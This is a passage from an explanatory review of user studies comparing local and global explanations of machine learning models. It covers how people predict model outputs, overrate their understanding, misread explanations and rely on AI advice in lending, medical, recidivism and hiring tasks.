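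The number of weights in an explanation was also a poor predictor of how well people remembered it. People with global or local explanations missed their explanation's own estimate by $231,600 on average, compared with $134,200 for people with group-level or incremental ones. The researchers had expected people to reproduce the global explanation's estimates most accurately, because it had the fewest numbers.

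A possible reason is the adjustment, which was about minus $1 million in the global explanation. Anyone who forgets it will be far off, however well they remember the value of a bathroom. When people later tried to recall the weights, the adjustment was the only one for which the type of explanation made a notable difference. Those with incremental explanations came $456,000 closer to it than those with global or local ones. (This test was hard on the local group, who had to supply general weights that they had never seen.)

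The experiment had no group without explanations. Participants saw the model's actual price after each house and could have learned a lot from those prices alone. So we know how the four types of explanation compare, but not how much any of them helped.

### What people thought of weights that change

Before the main experiment, Bo and colleagues asked 14 university students to think aloud while using the explanations. Everyone started with the global version and then tried one to three of the others. Most preferred weights that changed from house to house. One student found it unrealistic for a bathroom to be worth the same in every type of house, and only one found fixed weights more intuitive.

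The students judged the explanations by what they knew about houses, which happened to agree with the model. They would have had less knowledge to rely on with an unfamiliar subject. Some liked the incremental version because it had fewer numbers to remember, though one found the extra adding slow. Another believed it gave more accurate values, but it was slightly less faithful to the model than the group-level version.

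### Before and after seeing explanations

Researchers can measure what an explanation adds by testing the same people before and after they see it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, did this with 32 undergraduates who had each taken at least one computer science or statistics course. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted from census records whether someone earned over $50,000.

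The forward test had four steps:

1. Study 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. Predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the same new cases again.

Two further precautions made the test stricter than earlier ones. The new cases were shown without explanations, which could have revealed the model's prediction. The model was also wrong on half of these cases, so people could not do well just by working out the true answer.

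Hase and Bansal also ran a counterfactual simulation test. Participants saw a case, the model's output and an altered version of the case, and predicted the output for the altered version. In the second round, they could also see an explanation of the original case while predicting.

The researchers compared five kinds of explanation, all for single cases. The table shows how many percentage points each added to people's accuracy, with reviews and census records combined.

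| Explanation | Forward test, from memory | Counterfactual test, explanation in view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Similar known case | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Step-by-step path to a different output | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the 9.5-point gain from showing similar cases was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of data instead, the only significant result was LIME's 11.3-point gain on the census records. Two of the 20 results were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error were around ten points, so some of the other explanations may have helped too.

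In the forward test, average accuracy was about 70% before the explanations, and none of the five explanation methods clearly improved it. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples. Hase and Bansal suggest that similar cases may help only when people can see them next to the input. Studying the same 16 examples a second time could have improved accuracy by itself, but that would only have made the explanations look more helpful than they were.

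One of the reviews shows how a local explanation can fail on a new case. An anchor attributed the model's positive output to the word "bittersweet". The altered review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and the reader couldn't use it to predict the model's output. Likewise, Ana can't use the rule behind her refusal to predict whether the bank would approve her once her debt falls.

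### Predicting a language model's answers

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) applied the counterfactual test to language models, which can explain their answers in words. Participants saw a model's answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted how the model would answer a changed version, such as one about a sports car. They predicted more accurately when they also saw the model's explanation, even though such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

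Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, since the stronger one already predicted fairly well without them. If the same holds for people, beginners have more reason to put effort into an explanation than users who already know how the system tends to behave. Step-by-step reasoning helped the models no more than a justification written after the answer.

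The benefit may also depend on the kind of task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which explanations helped more with tasks that need a skill than with tasks that need knowledge.

Language models cost less than human participants, and some researchers now use them instead. *ConSim* (2025) describes a test that would suit the loan officer. The person or language model making the predictions gets a global explanation at the start, local explanations while studying examples, and no explanations during the test. However, a language model's score may not show how much effort the explanations would take a person. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models used this way can bypass the explanations. They also don't have a person's small working memory, so they could use a list of 150 weights without much difficulty.

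### Local explanations that reveal the answer

An experiment with images seems to show a large benefit from adding local explanations to a global one. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) asked 78 people to predict whether a neural network would label each of 40 images "zebra". The global explanation showed how much concepts such as stripes, a horse's shape and savannah generally contributed to that label. The local explanation gave the same kind of scores for each image.

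| Group | People | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 27 | 69% |
| Global | 28 | 65% |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% |

Unlike Hase and Bansal, the researchers gave participants an explanation of each image they had to judge. For a cross between a donkey and a zebra, all the scores were zero, and the network did not label it "zebra". Participants could have guessed this from the zeros without learning anything about how the network works. The 82% therefore measures how well they could infer the network's output from an explanation of it, and the explanations might not have helped them with images that had none.

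The study also had no group with only local explanations, so the global part may have added little, although some participants said they used it to decide how much weight to give each local score. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the task was local by nature and that many of the images were borderline cases, which a general description is least likely to help decide. All the participants were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and non-experts may find such scores much harder to use.

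### Working out the rule from examples

People given an accurate local explanation must still work out the general rule themselves. In an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), many participants could not do this even when the rule was very simple. All 200 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and about a third reported a technical background.

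Participants looked at wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line had a small peak (class A) or valley (class B) at a random place, among other bumps of similar size. A coloured band marked the part of the line that had determined the class, as a feature attribution would, but participants still had to notice whether that part went up or down. They practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

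To vary fidelity, the researchers slid the band sideways so that it covered only part of the peak or valley.

| Share of the band on the right place | Correct predictions | People who could state the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so at the two lowest levels people had learned almost nothing. The difference between 85% and 100% could be due to chance. Baer and colleagues think there may be a fidelity threshold somewhere above 70%, below which hardly anybody can find the rule.

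The 51 people given perfect explanations averaged 69% correct, but their scores varied widely. Twenty-three got at least 80% right, while many of the others stayed close to guessing. Only 12 of the 23 could say what the rule was. Some of the other 11 may have learned to recognize the pattern without being able to describe it, which would let them predict the model but not explain its decisions to someone else.

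A global explanation could have stated in one sentence that a peak in the marked part means A and a valley means B. Nobody in the experiment was given that sentence, so we can't tell how much it would have helped. Most people would probably have predicted better with it than after studying 20 local explanations.

### Complete and accurate explanations

Few models are simple enough to explain in a one-sentence rule, so a designer often has to choose between leaving things out and simplifying them. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguished these two compromises in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it covers the whole system. The loan model's three rules are sound and complete, while the two-rule surrogate is sound but incomplete.

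The researchers built a music recommender that first found artists through listeners with similar taste, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. They gave printed explanations to 17 people without a background in computer science. Some explanations were local, giving the reasons the system had chosen a particular song or artist, and others were global, listing the features it could use or showing the whole process as a flow chart. Participants listened to up to eight songs and said why they thought the system had recommended each one.

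Kulesza and colleagues measured each person's mental model of the system rather than testing their predictions. They counted correct statements about the system, subtracted incorrect ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

People given the complete and sound version had three of the four highest scores, including the top score of 8.4, while most of those given the medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the complete and sound version to overload people and the medium version to work best. People given sound but incomplete explanations also did badly. They had detailed accounts of the decision trees but no overview, and often said they were unsure or needed more information.

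People with complete explanations also thought the benefits were greater relative to the mental demand, effort and frustration. However, people trusted the explanations least when they were complete but heavily simplified. One participant could not understand why loudness kept appearing as the only reason given for a song.

Each version had only four or five people, so these differences are only suggestive. They seem to conflict with the heart disease experiment, where global explanations led to more mistakes. But the music listeners could use the same overview for several songs, so the extra reading had more chances to help them.

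Participants used the local sheets far more than the global ones. They referred to the sheet about the current song for almost every recommendation, and seldom to the flow chart. Yet about half of those who referred to the flow chart described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet, though they may have been the more interested participants. The song sheet was the only one that changed during the session, which probably drew attention to it.

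Even with a full list of the features, every participant assumed at some point that the system used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. Kulesza and colleagues suggest starting with the concrete explanation and letting people move up to the general one when they want it. At the bank, the officer would first see the rule behind Ana's refusal and could then open all three rules.

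## Tests of misreading and overrated understanding

A prediction test would record a mistaken belief about a model, such as the music listeners' idea that the recommender used a singer's tone of voice, only as a wrong answer. It wouldn't show whether people thought the explanation supported the belief, or how sure they were of it. Other researchers have measured both, partly with a method psychologists first used to ask people about everyday objects such as zips and can openers.

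### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 everyday things. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. After the ratings, they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the things worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They then rated their understanding lower than they had at the start.

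People think they understand how something works in more detail than they do, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. People notice the gap when they have to explain it or use what they know. They overrate their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four likely causes. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work together. They can't easily tell when an explanation of something complex is complete, and they rarely practise giving one. The second cause could easily affect Ana. If the bank's letter listed the model's six features, she might feel she knew how the model worked without knowing that it uses them in pairs.

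Some of the overrating may come from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" The person wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. Ratings of understanding in machine learning studies, such as the heart disease experiment, could have the same ambiguity.

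### Loan predictions shaded by Shapley values

Chromik and colleagues tested whether local explanations produce this illusion. Participants imagined lending money through a website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of missing a payment. The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees that used seven features, such as credit history and number of dependants.

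Red shading marked the values that raised an applicant's risk and blue shading the values that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger Shapley values. The starting point was 32%, the share of loans in the data that had defaulted. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could sort the table, load another 16 requests or enter an imaginary applicant to see the model's estimate.

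Forty people from a university mailing list took part under supervision by video, and 107 recruited online took part alone. Most people in both groups reported no practical knowledge of AI. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 1 meant they could name the features, 4 meant they understood the features' relative importance, and 7 meant they knew how much each value counted and how the features interacted.

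| Stage before the rating | Supervised | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking at predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing 50 to 100 words on how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Comparing their answers with the model's | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the supervised participants and 72% of the online ones rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. Writing a description led 48% of the supervised group to lower their ratings, but only 25% of the online group, whose average rating hardly changed until they saw their results. Chromik and colleagues think the online participants put in too little effort to notice the gaps in their understanding. The online group spent 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations and 6.7 minutes writing, compared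 with 9.8 and 10.9 minutes in the supervised group.

Six of the eight test questions asked which of five ranges contained the model's risk estimate for an applicant. The other two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, while guessing would average 1.86. Their answers were on average 1.07 and 1.22 ranges from the correct one, respectively, compared with 1.7 for guessing. People had therefore learned something about the model, but got about two thirds of the questions wrong.

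The explanations can't have caused all the overrating. Online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 after looking at predictions without explanations for up to a few minutes, and seeing the explanations raised that by only 0.42. Their final rating was 3.64, lower than the initial 4.33.

The test also required more than many participants had claimed to know. A rating of 4 meant understanding which features matter more than others, which isn't enough to tell an applicant with an 11% risk from one with a 29% risk, as participants had to do. Some people may have lowered their ratings because the test was hard. Since everyone saw the explanations before taking it, we can't tell how much its difficulty lowered the ratings.

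The experiment shows that people overrate what they learn from local explanations. No group saw a global explanation, so the experiment did not test whether people would overrate their understanding less after reading a description of the whole model.

### Generalizing from single cases

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud while they explored the table. They looked for patterns in the colours, then tried to turn these patterns into rules. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other features, but found an exception after loading more requests. Others built rules from a few striking cases. One rule, that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, left out the effect of another feature, such as gender.

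Some participants also assumed that a feature's effect always went in one direction, so that each extra dependant would change the risk in the same direction. When a case contradicted this, they called the model illogical. All six noticed that features interacted, but they often over- or underestimated how much. Shapley values made this harder to judge because they give each feature a separate number. In Ana's case, they split the refusal evenly between her missed payment and her debt.

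The participants understood the shading for individual applicants but had trouble deciding how typical each applicant was. Several said they didn't know when an exception should change their view of the model. Some asked for sets of similar applicants whose features had consistent effects. Bo and colleagues later tested this kind of group-level explanation with house prices.

Ana could make the same kind of mistake with only one case. The toy model approves 9 of the 32 combinations with debt above 40% of income, but after being refused, she might conclude that the bank refuses everyone with debt that high.

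### Questions with no answer in the explanation

The 2024 experiment by Xuan and colleagues included global explanations and directly tested what people read into each type of explanation. Its 200 participants were in Britain, and 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They saw predictions of whether a patient had a high or low risk of a chronic disease, based on measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). About half saw explanations of a decision tree, and the others saw explanations of a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Both models were simple enough for the explanations to match them exactly.

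Everyone saw four types of explanation, each for a different patient and disease:

- A decision surface, which is a map of how one patient's prediction changes with two of the features.
- A counterfactual, such as a sentence giving the glucose and BMI at which the patient's risk would have been low.
- A feature-importance chart for the whole model.
- The model's full structure.

For each type of explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. With the counterfactual, for example, participants could work out that lowering BMI alone would not have changed the prediction, because the explanation gave the smallest change that would. They couldn't tell from it whether glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven features for that patient.

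| Explanation | Scope | Correct when the answer was there | Correct when it was not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision surface | Local | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | Global | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | Local | 53% | 39% |
| Model structure | Global | 50% | about 27% |

(The three approximate figures follow from the 39% and the coefficients of the study's regression.)

Whether an explanation was local or global did not determine how easy it was to understand. The two local types were 32 percentage points apart on the first kind of statement, while local types averaged only 10 points above global ones. Element interactivity, meaning how many pieces of information the reader must consider together, may explain more of the pattern. To use a decision surface, the reader finds one point on a map. To use a counterfactual, the reader has to combine the patient's own values,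 the changed values and the fact that no smaller change would alter the prediction. Reading the full structure of a model can mean following several branches or adding up a weighted sum.

People's ratings of ease broadly matched these results. On a seven-point scale, they rated the decision surface about 2.3 points easier than the model structure. The times hardly differed, ranging from 2.94 minutes for counterfactuals to 3.16 minutes for the model structure. Xuan and colleagues interpret the longer times for global explanations as extra effort, but the 13-second difference is small compared with the difference in perceived difficulty.

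### Why people misread the easier types more

People answered most accurately with the decision surface and the importance chart when these contained the needed information, and least accurately when they didn't. Many assumed that the two features on the decision surface were the most important ones. Xuan and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as the cause, with people holding on to the idea that a feature that affects a prediction must matter most. The assumption is also reasonable in ordinary conversation where, as Tim Miller found, people expect an explanation to pick out the main causes. But an algorithm that plots two features may not have chosen them for their importance.

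People who saw the importance chart inferred that increasing certain features would raise a patient's risk, although the chart showed only how much the model relied on each feature. Similarly, if Ana saw the toy model's six equal bars, she could conclude that her three years in the same job had helped her application. Those years made no difference because she was asking for only 8,000.

Xuan and colleagues describe people misreading global explanations as local and local explanations as global. Their test of the first mistake is more direct. The statements about decision surfaces and counterfactuals concerned the importance of features for the same patient, so people who misjudged them were drawing wrong conclusions about one kind of local information from another. The clearest examples of people turning local explanations into general rules come from the lenders in Chromik and colleagues'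 study.

The evidence that easier explanations cause more misreading is also weaker than it first appears. People recognized the limits of counterfactuals significantly more often than the limits of the other three types of explanation. But how often they recognized the limits of the model structure, which was the hardest type to understand, did not differ significantly from the two easier types. People who scored better on the information in the explanations were no worse at recognizing what was missing.

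Confusion could account for part of the counterfactuals' advantage. Participants answered "cannot infer" about 1.9 times out of eight, although it was correct four times. By the table's estimates, about 1.1 of these answers were right and 0.8 were wrong. Someone who couldn't follow a counterfactual might have given this answer to both statements and been right about one by accident. However, the least confident participants gave it only slightly more often than average, so confusion probably isn't the whole explanation.

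The statements also differed between explanation types. One statement for the importance chart was that a higher BMI and age would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. Many people would believe this without looking at a chart, so participants may have answered from general knowledge instead of misreading the bars.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Xuan and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When the explanation contained the answer, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. When it didn't, people who wrongly chose true or false were more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't know. This reversal was statistically significant only for feature importance and model structure, the two global types. Global explanations therefore don't seem to protect people from overconfidence.

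Technical training doesn't fully protect people from these mistakes either. Chromik and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists took charts from explanation tools at face value and missed problems with the data and the model. But in Xuan and colleagues' experiment, people with more education did somewhat better on both kinds of statement.

Chromik and colleagues compare the risk of simple local explanations to the "easiness effect" in popular science, where laypeople who read simplified accounts underestimate how much they depend on experts. If model explanations have the same effect, a low rating of mental effort could be a bad sign as well as a good one. Ana would find a one-line counterfactual easy to read and might see no reason to ask what it left out. *Understanding, fast and shallow* also links the illusion to individual differences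 in a kind of memory performance associated with cognitive load, so some readers may be more prone to it.

### Stating the limits of an explanation

The simplest remedy is a warning, such as a note on a doctor's screen that an explanation applies to one patient and that glucose isn't necessarily the most important factor for others. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, doubt that this is enough. Any explanation leaves out so much that a full list of warnings would overwhelm readers, who would still have to understand and apply each one. Warnings also tell readers what not to conclude without giving them the information they wanted.

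*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that each explanation come with a card describing its valid interpretations and its limits. A card for counterfactuals about loans, for example, would describe the region in which the promised outcome holds, since a very small region could be hard for an applicant to reach. For Ana, the card might state that the bank would approve any debt up to 40% of her income if her other details stayed the same. This would be more useful than a general warning, but the paper leaves it to future studies to test whether such cards reduce misreading.

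### Adding a second explanation

The 2025 paper by Xuan and colleagues proposes pairing explanations so that each covers what readers are likely to misread in the other. The second explanation should add something new, may be broader or more detailed, and should overlap with the first enough for people to connect them but not so much that it repeats it. The paper expresses the gain from adding explanation Y to explanation X as

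$$IG(Y, X) = H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, and I(X;Y) is the amount that the two explanations share. Two explanations with nothing in common would give the largest possible gain, but readers might be unable to combine them, so some overlap is better. The formula can guide designers' thinking, but they would need a way to measure "intelligible information" before they could use it in practice. The paper suggests starting with an explanation's length and the number of new concepts in it.

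In one of its examples, a feature attribution identifies cholesterol as the main contributor to a patient's heart attack risk. The patient might then decide to lower only their cholesterol. A counterfactual would show that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would also change the prediction. A patient who saw only the counterfactual might think that blood pressure and exercise matter most, which the attribution would correct.

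Both explanations in this pair are local. The paper advises against combining a counterfactual with global feature importance, since readers may not see how a change for one person relates to a ranking of features for everyone. By this reasoning, Ana could have trouble connecting "reduce your debt to 40%" with six equal bars. The rule behind her refusal would fit better with the full list of rules, because she could find it in the list.

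In a later interview study, a second explanation didn't reliably correct people's mistakes. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The explanations were of three types, all local: feature attributions, counterfactuals, and curves showing how one applicant's score changed with a single feature. People usually understood what an explanation showed, but when asked for information it didn't contain, they often made assumptions, for example by treating the shape of a curve as evidence of how important the feature was.

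Participants could then use more explanations, first on a dashboard and later through a chatbot. The chatbot used a language model to choose an explanation that suited each question, and ordinary software then calculated it from the credit model. Many misreadings persisted with both tools. Someone who believes that a steep curve means the feature is important has no reason to look for a correction, and a new chart can answer their next question without correcting that belief.

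The researchers therefore changed the chatbot to deal with the misreading first. If Ana was looking at her own attribution and asked which feature mattered most to the bank in general, such a chatbot would tell her that the numbers applied only to her refusal, explain why they couldn't answer her question, and then show her an explanation that could. In an online experiment with 316 people, this approach made participants significantly better at recognizing unsupported conclusions, for both feature attributions and the curves.

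This is the best evidence so far that designers can reduce misreading, and it suggests that a warning tied to the reader's question works better than a general one. However, someone who can always ask the bank's chatbot may overrate what they would know without it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people can come to feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and that easier access will make this illusion worse.

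### Asking people to explain and testing them

Another approach is to get people to notice the gaps in their own understanding. In a study by Chromik and colleagues, writing a description lowered supervised participants' ratings of their understanding but had little effect on the ratings of those working alone online. Comparing their predictions with the model's led many people in both groups to lower their ratings. Afterwards, 85% of the supervised group and 69% of the online group agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding.

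People may rate their understanding lower without having found a particular mistake. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also makes people rate their understanding of unrelated things lower. Writing about the loan model could therefore have made people more modest in general without showing them which of their rules about rural borrowers or dependants was wrong.

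Feedback on predictions points to specific errors, and Chromik and colleagues showed participants the model's answer and the Shapley values for each test case. One think-aloud participant wanted to repeat the whole cycle and expected to understand the model much better the second time. Nobody took a second test, so we don't know whether that would have happened. A bank could test this by giving new loan officers several rounds of predictions and feedback during training. Ana has only one decision to understand, so she is unlikely to complete even one round.

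## Experiments on decisions made with local or global explanations

A bank gives its loan officers explanations mainly to help them make better decisions. An officer may misread a chart and still approve the right applicants, or understand the model well and still accept its bad advice. To measure how good the decisions are, researchers show people a case, a model's advice and an explanation, then compare each decision with the true outcome. People can over-rely on a model by accepting bad advice or under-rely on it by rejecting good advice.

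In Herm's experiment, medical students made the best decisions with the explanation they found easiest. But an explanation that makes good advice easier to accept could also make bad advice easier to accept, so an experiment needs to include both good and bad advice.

### Effort and accuracy on eight loan applications

Federico Cau and Lucio Davide Spano ran the loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* with 288 people, most of whom had little experience of lending. Each person accepted or rejected eight applications. One group worked alone, and another saw a model's advice, its confidence in that advice and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of local explanation each: similar applicants, Shapley values, an anchor or counterfactuals. The researchers chose the applications so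 that the model was right on only five of the eight. They didn't tell participants this, although a practice round with feedback had the same share of mistakes.

After each decision, people rated its difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). The table gives the results for those who had the model's advice.

| The model's advice | Its confidence | Correct decisions | Rated difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
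| Accept (right) | High | 90% | 3.1 |
| Reject (right) | High | 85% | 3.3 |
| Accept (right) | Low | 71% | 3.8 |
| Accept (right) | Low | 56% | 3.7 |
| Reject (right) | Low | 44% | 3.8 |
| Accept (wrong) | Low | 28% | 3.5 |
| Reject (wrong) | High | 27% | 3.4 |
| Accept (wrong) | High | 15% | 3.3 |

The difficulty ratings did not reflect how well people decided. Participants gave the same difficulty rating, 3.3, to an application that 85% of them got right and to one that 85% got wrong.

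Participants averaged 52% correct, when following the model every time would have scored 62.5%. They even followed it more often when it was wrong (77%) than when it was right (69%). They were probably influenced by the model's stated confidence, which was high for two of the three wrong predictions and two of the five right ones. High confidence made people much more likely to agree with the model and lowered the rated difficulty by about 0.4 points. People ranked the explanation as less important than the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy figures when confidence was high, and as equally important when it was low.

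No explanation improved accuracy enough to meet the study's strict threshold for significance. In a follow-up analysis, the interpretation of the results for counterfactuals depends on the baseline. If the baseline was wrong predictions, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the model was wrong and hardly changed them when it was right. The paper instead emphasizes that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct advice. It also reports that counterfactuals reduced mental load when the model was right, but this is relative to cases where the model was wrong, so the difference may partly reflect people working harder on the model's mistakes.

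Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than Shapley values, but counterfactuals seem to have protected them better against bad advice. The researchers ran many follow-up tests, so a new experiment would need to confirm the result before a bank could rely on it.

### A factor of 1.46 when the model is right

All four explanations in the loan experiment were local. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compares local and global explanations by combining some of that experiment's data with data from an experiment on screening job candidates. The 242 participants had seen either a feature attribution or what the paper calls a model-centric explanation.

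On the 1,066 decisions where the model was right, a local explanation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.46 (p = 0.030). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The fitted equation for the chance p of a correct decision is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -0.03 + 1.04H + 0.38L + 0.06HL$$

where H is 1 if the model's confidence was high and L is 1 if the explanation was local. (The factor of 1.46 is e^0.38.) With low confidence, the equation gives 49% correct for model-centric explanations and 59% for local ones. With high confidence, it gives 73% and 81%. The paper puts the gain at "about 6%", but its coefficients imply 8 or 9 percentage points.

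When the model is right, people can decide correctly only by agreeing with it. Those given local explanations may therefore have been better at recognizing good advice, or just more inclined to take any advice.

It's also doubtful that the experiment compared local explanations with global ones. The model-centric explanations in the loan task were anchors, which most researchers class as local. The hiring data come from *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2025 study by Cau and Spano in which participants could request explanations. That study lists four types: local explanations of the model, global descriptions of its training data, a local and global combination, and a hybrid. None is a purely global explanation of the model. The factor of 1.46 may therefore reflect the difference between attributions and rules more than the difference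 between local and global explanations.

The number of people in each experiment is uncertain. The reported counts are 146 from the loan experiment and 96 from the hiring experiment. But the loan participants were two of six equal groups from a study of 288, which would be 96 people, so the two counts may be swapped.

The original hiring study found no significant difference in accuracy or over-reliance between its four types, but found that people who asked for help were less confident in their decisions.

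### Over-reliance and need for cognition

People who enjoy effortful thinking might get more out of explanations that take effort to use. Cau and Spano measured this personality trait, called need for cognition, with six statements, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", and divided people into low and high groups at the median score.

When the model was wrong and had low confidence, local explanations seemed to reduce over-reliance among people with low need for cognition and increase it among people with high need for cognition. The paper suggests that concrete details helped the first group resist copying the model's answer, while the second group thought about the details long enough to convince themselves that the answer was right.

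This finding is fragile because it rests on 133 decisions, and the test for a difference between the two groups only just reached significance (p = 0.041). The percentages in the text also don't clearly follow from the coefficients, which the paper labels as describing the hiring task.

| People who followed the wrong advice | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low need for cognition, as printed | 28% | 11% |
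| Low need for cognition, from the coefficients | 81% | 62% |
| High need for cognition, as printed | 17% | 24% |
| High need for cognition, from the coefficients | 67% | 80% |

Both versions show the same reversal, but most people resist bad advice in one and accept it in the other. The printed figures could describe some other baseline, such as the loan task. That would be hard to reconcile with the loan experiment, where 72% of people shown the model's advice followed it on its only wrong, low-confidence prediction. Because there was only one such prediction, the loan evidence for this result comes from decisions about a single applicant.

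The researchers call their analysis confirmatory, but they had already analysed both data sets. They had found no effect of need for cognition on accuracy (p = 0.78) or rated difficulty (p = 0.47) in the loan experiment, or on accuracy or over-reliance in the hiring study. An interaction can exist without an overall effect, so these results don't rule out the reversal. But a bank has little reason yet to test its officers' personalities before choosing which explanations to show them.

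Earlier research is mixed too. Martijn Millecamp and colleagues found in 2019 that explanations of music recommendations made people with low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with high need for cognition less confident. They found no such effect in a 2020 follow-up. One difference was that people had to open the explanations themselves in the 2019 study, while the later version always displayed them, so personality may matter more when people have to choose to make an effort.

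### Judging whether a model is fair

Some decisions concern the model itself, such as when a bank's lawyer judges whether it treats applicants fairly. Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, studied such judgements with more than 160 people and a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They automatically generated four styles of explanation, two local and two global.

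The experiment included both unfairness across a whole model, caused by biased training data, and unfair treatment of particular cases in some regions of the data. Local explanations exposed the case-specific unfairness better, while global explanations tended to raise people's confidence in the model. People's existing views on algorithmic fairness made a difference, but their need for cognition did not.

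Both kinds of explanation can be accurate and still leave different impressions. Suppose the bank's model used an applicant's postcode only to settle borderline cases. A global importance chart would show a very short bar for postcode, which looks harmless. A counterfactual for one refused applicant might show that the bank would have approved the same person at another address. The lawyer would probably find the counterfactual more alarming, and it takes less effort to understand, but it doesn't show how many applicants this happened to.

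Greater confidence after a global explanation is therefore an improvement only if the model is fair, and a failure otherwise. An auditor has to look at individual cases to find individual injustices, and count them across many cases to learn how common they are. Neither a single local explanation nor an importance chart provides that count.

### Global importance or local contributions

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) showed some participants global feature importance and others a closely related local format, feature attributions, which the study calls feature contributions. The remaining participants saw similar cases, counterfactuals or no explanation.

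In one task, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. Each person made 32 predictions, first alone and then after seeing the model's answer. Comparing the predictions from before and after shows when the model changed somebody's mind.

Wang and Yin held that an explanation should improve people's understanding of the model, help them notice when the model is uncertain, and lead them to trust it when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong. When people predicted reoffending, local feature contributions met more of these aims than the other formats, including global feature importance. In the forest task, many of the explanations met none of the aims.

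The likely reason is what people already knew. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they had more prior knowledge about reoffending than about forests. Someone who reads that an earlier conviction pushed a prediction up can ask whether that makes sense for this defendant. Few people can do the same with the elevation of a hillside. Ford and Keane's participants had similar trouble noticing mistakes in an unfamiliar script, even with examples in front of them. (The two prediction tasks also differ in other ways, such as how much people care about the outcome, so prior knowledge may not be the whole story.)

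Counterfactuals did not seem to improve how well people's trust matched the model's correctness, even for predictions about reoffending. This does not fit well with the loan experiment, where counterfactuals may have helped people resist wrong advice.

These results suggest that local contributions would help the loan officer more than a general ranking of features. Someone with no experience of lending might not find either very useful.

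### Learning about the model before deciding

According to cognitive load theory, it is better to give general teaching before specific help with each case. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested a similar idea in a task where participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half of the 1,600 reviews were genuine, and people who had never stayed at the hotels wrote the other half.

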